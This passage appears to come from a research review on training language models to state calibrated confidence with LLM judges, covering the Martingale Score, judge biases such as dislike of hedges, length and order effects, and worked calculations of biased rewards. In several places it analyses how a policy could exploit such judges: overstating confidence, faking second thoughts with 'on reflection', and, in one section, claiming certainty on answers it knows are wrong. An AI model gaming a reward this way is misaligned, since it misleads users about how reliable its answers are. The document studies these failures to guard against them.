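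The developer could split the slope into a contribution from each response, equal to the change in belief multiplied by the earlier belief minus the batch average. If the average is 0.5, a move from 0.8 to 0.9 contributes +0.03 and a move from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes −0.06. In a batch with a positive slope, the reward would then favour the second move even where the evidence clearly supported the first, and such mistakes average out only over many responses.

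Even detecting the slope takes many responses. With the variances used above (0.05 for beliefs and 0.02 for changes), a slope of 0.031 is twice its standard error only after about 1,700 independent changes. Even the large batches used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero contained less than a third as many responses.

Rewards for a single change of belief exist, but they need more information. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards each turn by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the policy's probability of the true answer. A turn that raises this probability from 25% to 50% gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but computing the reward requires knowing the answer. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a reported belief for being close to the true posterior, so it needs tasks where a program can compute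 that posterior.

More seriously, a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score. If it writes 0.6 at both the start and the end, whatever it has read in between, every change is zero and so is the slope. The movement check doesn't catch this either, because the movement and the loss of uncertainty are both zero, and therefore equal. In the cup game, a player who stays at 50% after hearing the detector and one who updates correctly both have a slope of zero, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.16.

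The reward therefore needs an accuracy term, which requires questions with known answers. On those questions, the Martingale Score adds little, because a strictly proper scoring rule applied at each stage already favours correct posteriors, which have a slope of zero. The score would be most useful on questions nobody can check, but there nothing stops the policy from keeping its beliefs fixed.

A developer could mix the two kinds of question, rewarding accuracy on resolved forecasts and a slope of zero on everything else. But a policy can easily distinguish a forecast from a moral argument, so it might learn to update its beliefs only on forecasts. The developer could also have the judge grade whether the policy took account of the new evidence, as Chai and colleagues do. That would address the problem, but the reward would again depend on the judge's opinion.

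The judge's errors would also distort this reward. With the noise in the earlier example, a policy with a measured slope of zero would have a true slope of +0.04, so training would leave it slightly entrenched. With the shrinking judge, the true slope would be −0.11, so training would teach the policy to back away from whatever it believed.

### Attempts to train it

He and colleagues leave training on the score to future work. They suggest that if such training lowered both the slope and the Brier score, this would be new evidence that the score measures something real.

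Two posts from an Anthropic fellowship programme come close to the idea. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses the martingale property to measure confirmation bias, one of its several tests of truth-seeking. Training on one of these measures seldom improved the others, and about half the time it was useless or harmful outside the training conditions. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward did improve forecasting, including calibration. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* presents the accompanying software, which includes the martingale property among its metrics and can train models on the same signals. Neither post reports results for a model trained on the martingale measure.

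*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test, and it uses no judge. Kim and colleagues had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their previous answers, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The task provides no new evidence, so the probabilities shouldn't drift on average, but they did over roughly the first five answers. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to make their early predictions match the average of their later ones.

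This avoids the batch problem because the program continues the same question many times and compares the current belief with the average later belief. A judge-based version could sample several continuations of one piece of reasoning. This would work only if the reasoning itself caused the changes in belief. If every continuation included the same convincing document, the beliefs should all move in the same direction, and so should their average.

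The fine-tuning greatly reduced the drift, but its effect on calibration was uneven. The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions. "Sample answers" are answers the same model gave separately, which Kim and colleagues added to the prompt.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, no fine-tuning | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuned, one sample answer | 0.114 | 0.194 |
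| Fine-tuned, five sample answers | 0.067 | 0.085 |

Calibration got worse with one sample answer and better with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration. Their experiment used repeated answers to short questions, with no evidence to weigh, so it only indirectly tests whether training on He and colleagues' score would work. Still, it suggests that a developer who trains on the score should measure calibration separately.

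### Stated beliefs and internal ones

The judge reads only what the policy writes. He et al. chose this deliberately, because stated confidence is what users see and researchers don't agree on how to measure what a model believes internally. But a slope computed from text may reflect how the policy writes more than how it reasons.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared the internal and stated beliefs of three open-weight models playing games with hidden information, such as a simplified poker in which the other players' cards are secret. They estimated internal beliefs by training a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model as it is about to act. They obtained stated beliefs by asking the model.

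The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five comparisons. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the model's internal state.

Sobotka and colleagues also compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires, measuring both in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. In the cup game, a beep should raise the log-odds of cup 2 against cup 4 by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, which takes a player from 50% to 80%. A player who goes only to 55% has moved by 0.20. They then calculated the correlation between the actual and required changes across many games.

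In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as the games went on. The internal correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the others. In the simplest game, the internal updates of Llama 3.1 70B were about the right size at first and later became too small.

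A judge that read only the early statements would therefore have underestimated how well these models updated. The gap also means that training on a judge's readings could improve the wording of the beliefs without changing the internal updating, or the reverse.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because Sobotka and colleagues trained them on the right answers. A probe finds the most accurate information that a simple formula can extract, whether or not the model uses it. To check that the probes weren't solving the games themselves, they trained the same kind of formula on only the facts in the prompt. This formula was nearly as accurate as the probes only when predicting the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. On the harder questions, therefore, the models had done some of the inference themselves.

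The models didn't make good use of their beliefs. In the simplest game, the model would have earned more about 95% of the time by choosing the best action for its internal belief. The same was true of its stated beliefs, so even a judge that read every belief perfectly would miss much of what went wrong.

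## Judge biases that affect expressed confidence

When a judge infers a belief from prose, features such as hedging and length can raise or lower the score even though they have no bearing on whether the belief is justified. If a feature consistently causes the same error, the judge is biased, and the policy can earn more reward by writing text that has the feature.

Most of the evidence comes from fixed test sets. Researchers change one feature of a text, try to keep the content the same, and count how often the judge's verdict changes. This can show that a judge has a bias, but not that a policy trained on its scores would learn to exploit it. Few experiments also train a policy and measure its confidence.

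### Hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether a hedge makes a judge reject a correct answer. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and an early Bing chatbot. GPT-4o inserted a phrase expressing certainty, such as "I am confident", or uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers checked the results by hand. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and one version of the response, and replied only whether the response was correct, so the inserted phrase should not have affected the verdict.

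This table shows the percentage of GPT-4's 844 right answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No phrase | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

(The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that liked hedges. Its main table seems to have swapped that judge's results for right and wrong answers, because the detailed results in the appendix give the figures above.)

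All five judges also accepted fewer of GPT-4's wrong answers when those answers contained a hedge. A policy trained on their verdicts would therefore gain by dropping hedges, whether or not its answers were right. Phrases of certainty didn't help either, so the policy would do best to state everything plainly. Readers usually take a plain statement as confident, so the policy would still sound too sure of its doubtful answers.

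Nine people graded 100 of the responses, with three people assigned to each version. They were right 87.3% of the time when the response had no phrase or a phrase of certainty, and 87.0% when it had a phrase of uncertainty, a difference of one verdict out of 300. The test is too small to rule out a fall of a few points, but it would probably have detected a fall as large as GPT-4o's, whose accuracy dropped by about 10 points across all 2,000 responses.

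However, some of the inserted phrases were more than hedges. About a fifth of the phrases of uncertainty were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". A judge could reasonably treat the first two as refusals to answer and the third as a denial. If GPT-4o had rejected every response with one of these three phrases and ignored the other phrases of uncertainty, its acceptance rate would have fallen by about as much as it did. The same behavior would explain less than half of the fall for Llama-3-8B.

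The judges also compared pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. Llama-3-70B picked the right one 88.5% of the time when neither contained a phrase expressing confidence or uncertainty, but only 72.0% when the right one contained a hedge. In a separate comparison of ordinary responses, it preferred GPT-4o to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses cut this to 22.8%.

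Prompting did not reliably reduce the effect of the hedge. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before choosing between two responses, the drop caused by the hedge shrank from 16.5 points to 7.7. But when the judge graded GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 3.0 points to 13.6. Warning the judge that such phrases may be deceiving made little difference in either case. If the developer only needs the judge to decide whether an answer is correct, it is safer to show the judge the answer without the stated confidence and use that confidence only in the scoring rule.

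All of these judges are old by now. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones on twelve biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. For assertiveness, they took pairs of responses that people had ranked and rewrote the better response to sound less sure and the worse one to sound more sure. They then measured how often a judge that had originally picked the better response switched to the worse one. Counting only verdicts that were right at first helps separate bias from poor understanding of the question, because it excludes pairs the judge got wrong from the start.

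The table shows these switches as percentages. The last three columns come up again below.

| Judge | Assertiveness | Length | Order | "Wait" between responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 13.5 |
| Prometheus-7B (trained as a judge) | 68.4 | 51.2 | 30.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 30.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
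| Kimi K2 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 11.9 |

The bias against unsure-sounding text has clearly shrunk in the stronger judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5.9% is only about 18 verdicts, and some of those may be noise, because any rewriting changes a few verdicts. However, the true rates could also be higher, because Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better response. This filter removes pairs whose meaning changed by accident, but it also removes the pairs most likely to fool a strong judge.

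Hedging doesn't always count against a response. In the preference data analysed in *JudgeProfile* (2026), the more assertive of two responses won about 65% of the time, but so did the one that qualified its claims more. The response with more hedging won 54% of the time. These are correlations, and a response that hedges may also be more careful in other ways. They suggest that a judge can favor a specific reservation, such as "this holds only for adults", but penalize a bare "I'm not sure". A policy might then learn to add thoughtful-sounding reservations without stating how confident it is.

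### High stated confidence

A reward model is a judge trained to output a score directly, usually on data showing which of two responses people preferred. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whether or not the response was correct. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites it as evidence that training on human preferences makes models express high certainty even when they are wrong.

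Later evidence is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confidence in current models, describes work by Xie and colleagues (2026) that agrees with the earlier evidence. Xie and colleagues found that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximize a reward become overconfident by exploiting the reward.

But in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on scores from a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the Llama model's average stated confidence did not change. In Zhou and colleagues' assertiveness test, the same reward model switched in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 21.6% for an earlier version. This evidence comes from one small model and one reward model, so we shouldn't conclude that the problem has gone away,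 but developers can no longer assume that every reward model has it.

### Length

Judges often prefer longer responses. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues cut the right solutions to mathematics problems down to their final answers, about two tokens each, and left the wrong solutions at about 139 tokens. Across eight judges, the verdict changed from right to wrong in 31.3% of the examples. That overstates the bias, since a solution without any working gives the judge less to check and is arguably worse. Zhou and colleagues used less extreme rewrites and found that DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still switched verdicts in 11% to 31% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 41%.

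A length bias could raise or lower expressed confidence. It could reward a policy for expressing doubt, because reservations add words, but it could equally reward a long, authoritative explanation of a guess. In the loop that scores changes of belief, it would reward a longer account of the evidence even if the new probability were no better.

The usual remedies can do more harm than the bias. One is to subtract a per-token penalty from the reward, which Lamparth and colleagues tried in the experiment above. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty they tried.

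| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-text trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became more confident while getting far more questions wrong. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked. This is the clearest case here of a judge's reward changing a policy's confidence during training, and the change came from a penalty meant to correct that reward.

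Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. But it could occur even if the reward model had no strong preference for confidence, because the length penalty itself rewards the policy for dropping hedges. At the largest penalty, removing a ten-token hedge raises the reward by 0.8. Either way, a low assertiveness score on a fixed test didn't prevent the policy from becoming more confident.

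Another remedy is to estimate how much of the score length explains, then remove that part. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) mentions a regression-based correction of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues tested a similar published method on five reward models. Across a whole set of chat prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the correction made the four strongest reward models favour shorter ones, and for three of them this new preference was stronger than the original correlation. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the policy would have learned from the new bias.

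Yang and colleagues add a second model that checks each verdict for bias, instead of adjusting the judge's score. If it finds any, it explains the problem and the judge tries again. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, GPT-4o's accuracy on the shortened solutions rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 20.2% to 92.0%. The average gain across all the tests, which also covered three other biases, was 18.5 points. Some of the gain may not come from removing bias, because the detector is itself a reasoning model and may work out the right answer and tell the judge. That would help less with belief-updating, where there is no answer to work out. The detector also adds at least one model call to every verdict.

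### Order and second thoughts

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect the verdict. Yang and colleagues found this effect in 12.9% of their examples. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 switched to the worse response in 7.9% of cases when that response came first, and Kimi K2 did so in 25.4%.

Position bias doesn't arise when a judge scores one response at a time. When the judge compares pairs, the developer can run it once in each order and average the verdicts, as *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* did. This cancels a constant preference for either position but doubles the number of judge calls. Randomizing the order needs only one call per pair and turns most of the bias into noise.

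Training the judge reduces position bias less than it seems to. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter judge, then swapped the order of the responses it was comparing. Its verdict stayed the same in 84.5% of cases, up from 77.1% before training. The original model favoured the first response in 13.0% of cases and the second in 9.9%, while the trained judge favoured the first in 5.4% and the second in 10.1%. Chen and colleagues' description of the result as more balanced is true only of the total number of errors, which fell, because the gap between the two positions grew from 3.0 points to 4.7 and shifted to favour the second response.

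Reading order matters more when the judge grades belief updates, because it reads the policy's old belief first and its new belief second. The developer can't randomize that order without hiding which belief came later. A judge that tends to favour whatever it reads last will reward the policy for changing its mind regardless of the evidence.

The "wait" column in the table above suggests this could happen. Zhou and colleagues put the better response first and inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two, so the second looked like a correction of the first. The inserted words contain no evidence, yet the newer judges in the table switched to the worse response in 7% to 12% of cases. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to fake second thoughts by writing "on reflection" and moving its probability a little, which would look like open-mindedness.

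A related bias favours agreement with the user. As judges, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched between 8% and 15% of their correct verdicts when the worse response agreed with or flattered the user more. If the user objects to an answer without giving a reason, a judge with this bias rewards the policy for giving in.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on examples with deliberately added biases and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Their test pairs consist of separate responses and don't show one writer's belief before and after new evidence, so a developer who trains a judge this way should still test it on changes of belief.

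### Text like the judge's own

Judges may also prefer their own text, a bias called self-preference or self-enhancement. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* lists it among the known biases, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that it is a particular risk when a model scores its own outputs. Neither paper measures its effect on confidence. The bias could affect He and colleagues' results in the last section, since GPT-4o's own reasoning was among the texts it judged.

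If the policy served as its own judge, self-preference would not change the group-relative advantages in GRPO as long as it added a constant bonus to the policy's own text. All the responses in a group come from the same policy, so each would get the same bonus.

If the judge favours text that resembles what it would usually write, it gives the highest reward to the most typical response and a lower one to a response that expresses an unusual but justified doubt. The judge and the policy also share mistakes. Suppose seven of the policy's eight responses confidently give the wrong year for a treaty, 1848, and the eighth gives 1849 as a possibility. A judge that makes the same mistake will mark the first seven as right and the eighth as needlessly unsure, so training makes the policy more confident in its error.

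Using a judge from another model family would remove the judge's preference for its own text. It would only partly prevent shared mistakes, because models trained on similar text will learn many of the same falsehoods. With a reference answer, the judge would detect the wrong year in this example even if it were the same model as the policy.

### When the judge doesn't know the subject

A judge with no preference for confident wording can still penalize justified doubt if it is wrong about the subject. Suppose two medical trials disagree about a drug, and the policy's answer gives a 60% chance that the drug works. A judge with information about only the favourable trial would treat the matter as settled and mark the answer as underconfident, while a judge with information about only the unfavourable trial would mark it as overconfident.

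Zhou and colleagues classify such mistakes as errors because the judge assesses the right thing but gets it wrong. The distinction matters less for the policy. If the judge lacks knowledge of many unrelated subjects, its errors may partly cancel out across a large batch. But if it consistently misses the reasons for doubt in some field, the policy will learn to sound certain there.

We expect a judge to grade better when it can answer the question itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task, but does not measure this effect. The best test would be to have the judge answer each question before grading responses to it, then compare its grading accuracy on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

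Some indirect evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' test of *concreteness bias*, in which the worse response contains extra figures and technical terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the worse response in 1.7% of cases and Kimi K2 in 1.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo switched in 45.5% and Prometheus-7B in 68.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that broader knowledge helps the larger general-purpose models. This is plausible because a judge that can't check a figure must rely mostly on how convincing it looks. But the judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

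Giving the judge a reference answer supplies the missing knowledge but introduces the hindsight problem described earlier. It doesn't remove the other biases, since GPT-4o had the reference answer when it rejected so many hedged responses. The developer could also let the judge withhold a verdict, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* notes that it remains unclear whether judges can recognize when they lack enough basis for one.

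### Overconfidence in the judge's own verdicts

A judge that knew when it was likely to be wrong would be easier to use, because the developer could give its doubtful verdicts less weight. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared several ways of estimating how likely a verdict is to be right:

- asking the judge to state its confidence
- sampling ten verdicts and taking the share that agree with the most common one
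- training a linear probe, the kind of simple formula described in the last section, to predict from the judge's internal state whether the verdict is right

They trained the probe with the Brier score. The table gives each method's ECE (lower is better) for two judges on three tests. The probe's training data included other examples from the first test but none from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test | Judge | Stated confidence | Ten verdicts | Probe |
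|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The judges' stated confidence was generally too high. It looks well calibrated on RewardBench because that test is easy enough that a judge that is nearly always sure is nearly always right. The probe is more cautious, which improves calibration on the harder tests but worsens it on RewardBench. A developer should choose between stated confidence and the probe using examples about as difficult as the ones in training. The probe needs access to the judge's internal state, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

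Newer models may be no better than older ones at detecting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six frontier models to identify which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict whether the verdict was right or tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had given it than to whether the verdict was right. The task is narrow, and models' confidence may be more accurate on ordinary questions.

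An overconfident judge distorts the reward most when it grades the policy's confidence against its own, because it then marks warranted uncertainty as underconfidence. Weighting the reward by the judge's confidence helps little if the judge is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

Judge training can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues gave their judge 2 points for ranking two responses correctly, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the gap between their scores was also at least as wide as in the reference scores. A second term gave 1 point for matching the reference scores exactly, or 0.6 for a correct ranking with scores off by no more than two points in total. A judge that greatly exaggerated the gap therefore lost more from the second term than it gained from the bonus. But when the ranking was correct and the scores were slightly off, a gap that was too wide earned 0.8 from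 the bonus and second term combined, while one that was too narrow earned only 0.6. This gave the judge a small incentive to exaggerate when it was unsure.

### Likely effects on the policy

This table gives the likely effect of each bias on a policy trained with the judge's scores. Only the length-penalty effect was measured in a trained policy. The others are inferences.

| Bias or correction | Evidence | Likely effect on the policy |
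|---|---|---|
| Dislike of hedges | Fixed tests in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* and by Zhou and colleagues; weaker in newer judges | Plain statements where doubt is justified |
| Preference for high stated confidence | Leng and colleagues; no rise in confidence in Lamparth and colleagues' training without a penalty | Overconfidence, depending on the reward model |
| Preference for length | Fixed tests by Yang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues | Longer text, with either more reservations or more assertions |
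| Length penalty | Training by Lamparth and colleagues | Higher confidence and lower accuracy |
| Order of responses | Fixed tests by Yang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues | Mostly noise if the order is random; needless changes of belief if the new belief always comes last |
| Preference for apparent second thoughts | Fixed test by Zhou and colleagues | Changes of mind without new evidence |
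| Preference for the judge's own text | Warnings in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* and *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Confidence in errors that the policy and judge share |
| Ignorance of the subject | Indirect, from Zhou and colleagues' concreteness test | Too much or too little confidence, depending on the judge's mistake |
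| Overconfidence in its own verdicts | Fixed tests by Radharapu and colleagues | Overconfidence, if the judge uses its own confidence as the standard |

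## How a biased score changes what the model learns

A judge's bias affects training only if it changes which responses earn the most reward. A strictly proper scoring rule has a known best answer, so for simple biases we can calculate how far the bias moves it. The next three calculations are our own illustrations, and they assume that training finds the response with the highest average reward, which real training only approximates.

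As in the RLCR formula, *p* is the chance that the policy's answer is right and *q* is the confidence it states.

### A bonus for sounding sure

Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, plus a bonus of *λq* because the judge likes confident text. With *λ* = 0.2, a response that claims certainty gets 0.2 more than one that states 0%. The average reward is

1 − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) + *λq*

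Each small increase in *q* adds *λ* times that increase to the expected reward through the bonus and subtracts 2(*q* − *p*) times that increase through the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore highest at *q* = *p* + *λ*/2, or at *q* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *λ* = 0.2, the policy does best by adding ten percentage points to its honest confidence, and by claiming certainty whenever it is at least 90% sure.

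The effect is large because the Brier score hardly penalizes small errors. Overstating confidence by ten percentage points increases the Brier penalty by only 0.01 but increases the bonus by 0.02. A developer tracking the Brier score could easily miss the problem, because the score would worsen by just 0.01 while the ECE rose from 0 to 0.10.

Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. If we add the same bonus to RLCR, the average reward at the best confidence becomes (*p* + *λ*/2)² instead of *p*². This still grows with *p*, so the policy gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

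The effect of a judge's bonus depends on how it changes with stated confidence. Adding 0.2 to every response doesn't change which confidence earns the most reward, but a sharp threshold can change it a lot. Suppose the judge deducts 0.2 from any response that states less than 80%. A policy with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.04 by claiming 80% but avoids the deduction. Claiming 80% also increases the reward for any honest confidence between about 35% and 80%, so the policy would state 80% for all of them.

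Tan and colleagues compared eight reward schemes that treat overconfidence more or less leniently, and found that the shape of the reward affects real training. The exception was one model on one mathematics dataset, where frequent format errors lowered accuracy. Stating the honest confidence was an optimal choice under all eight schemes, so a reward can influence a policy's confidence even without changing the optimum.

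### A judge that decides which answers are right

Now suppose the judge only decides whether the answer is right, and a program applies the scoring rule to that verdict. The judge accepts wrong answers at a rate *α* and rejects right ones at a rate *β*. The chance that it accepts the policy's answer is

*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

Under a strictly proper rule, the policy does best by stating the chance that the judge will mark its answer correct, because the rule scores its confidence against the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (*α* = 0.10) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*β* = 0.05). An honest confidence of 30% then becomes 0.285 + 0.07 = 35.5%, and an honest 90% becomes 0.855 + 0.01 = 86.5%. The policy is calibrated to the judge's verdicts rather than to the truth, so it would look perfectly calibrated if the developer tested it with the same judge.

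Even a good judge can distort low probabilities. The judge that Chandak and colleagues used to match forecasts to reference answers may get up to 5% of its verdicts wrong. If it rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the policy would learn to assign 9.5% to a guess with a 5% chance of being right, almost twice the true probability.

Error rates can be much higher. On hard mathematics problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers and recognized only 65% of right ones. A policy trained to match such verdicts would state about 59% confidence in an answer with a 90% chance of being right. This figure is a prediction from the formula, since their policy didn't state its confidence. Tan and colleagues also warn that errors in marking answers may carry over into the confidence a policy learns.

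If the error rates are constant and known, the developer can easily reverse the distortion. Subtracting *α* from the stated confidence and dividing the result by 1 − *α* − *β* turns 35.5% back into 30%.

This correction fails if the judge accepts more wrong answers when they sound sure, because the policy can then influence the verdict through its tone. Suppose *α* = 0.2*q*, so the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers stated with 50% confidence and 20% of those stated with certainty. If *m* is the chance of acceptance, the average RLCR reward is 2*mq* − *q*². Since *m* now depends on *q*, the best confidence becomes

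*q* = *p*(1 − *β*) / (1 − 0.4(1 − *p*))

This table compares the two cases, with *β* = 0.05 in both.

| Chance of being right | Best confidence if *α* = 0.10 | Best confidence if *α* = 0.2*q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 75.6% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 89.1% |

When tone affects the judge's verdict, the policy becomes overconfident even relative to the judge's acceptance rate. For answers with a 30% chance of being right, it states 39.6% confidence, although the judge accepts only 34% of them.

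If tone affects the judge more strongly, training can reward lying. Under RLCR, an answer stated with certainty receives 1 if the judge accepts it and −1 if not. If the judge accepts more than half of such answers when they are wrong, the policy gains by claiming certainty even when it knows the answer is wrong. This is another reason to remove the stated confidence before the judge sees the answer.

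### What survives the comparison between responses

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, which removes some errors in the reward but not others. Suppose four responses to one question state either 90% or 60% confidence and are either right or wrong. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score. In the last two columns, the judge also deducts 0.5 from each response that states 60%. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

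| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward with deduction | Advantage with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% sure | 0.99 | +0.43 | 0.99 | +0.77 |
| Right, 60% sure | 0.84 | +0.23 | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 60% sure | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.14 | −0.37 |
| Wrong, 90% sure | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.19 | −0.30 |

If the judge scored all four responses 0.3 too low, their average would also fall by 0.3, and every advantage would stay the same. The deduction for hedging does change the advantages, because it applies to only two of the responses. The hedged error now scores below the confident error, and training makes the hedged right answer less likely.

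The deduction has to exceed 0.45 to reverse the order of the two errors, but a much smaller one can do harm. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 90% earns 0.67, so a deduction of 0.09 removes the advantage of stating the true probability. A developer who checked only whether the judge ranked these four responses correctly would miss biases up to five times as large as the one needed to cause overconfidence.

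Bias matters most when the responses in a group are equally good. In 57% of the groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. A perfect answer checker would give all eight the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. A judge will usually give them slightly different scores, and any feature that causes the difference, such as a confident tone, determines the direction of the update.

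### Overconfidence without a biased judge

As we saw in the cup game, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can make GRPO train a model to be falsely certain even when the reward is correct. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithmic score against real experimental results, with no judge.

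Ordinary GRPO, which includes the division, produced an ECE of 0.29. Removing the division lowered the ECE to 0.04, with almost the same accuracy (67% and 68%). In a simpler simulation with known true probabilities, ordinary GRPO taught the model to state the lowest available probability whenever the true probability was below 50% and the highest whenever it was above.

Bereket and Leskovec trace this to a feedback loop. Once most of the policy's predictions are above 50%, its rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, shows that the division can instead flatten the stated probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

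Training with exact answer-checking can also cause overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models already overconfident about mathematics problems became more overconfident when trained this way. An overconfident policy is therefore weak evidence of a biased judge. To show that the judge caused the overconfidence, an experiment has to change only the judge.

### Changing only the reward model

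Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They found that reward models favour high stated confidence, then retrained one on pairs of responses with random confidence scores, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one.

They then used PPO to train two copies of Llama3-8B on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. One copy received its reward from the original reward model and the other from the retrained one. The table gives the ECE when the models answered without reasoning first.

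| Test | Before PPO | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.495 | 0.385 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
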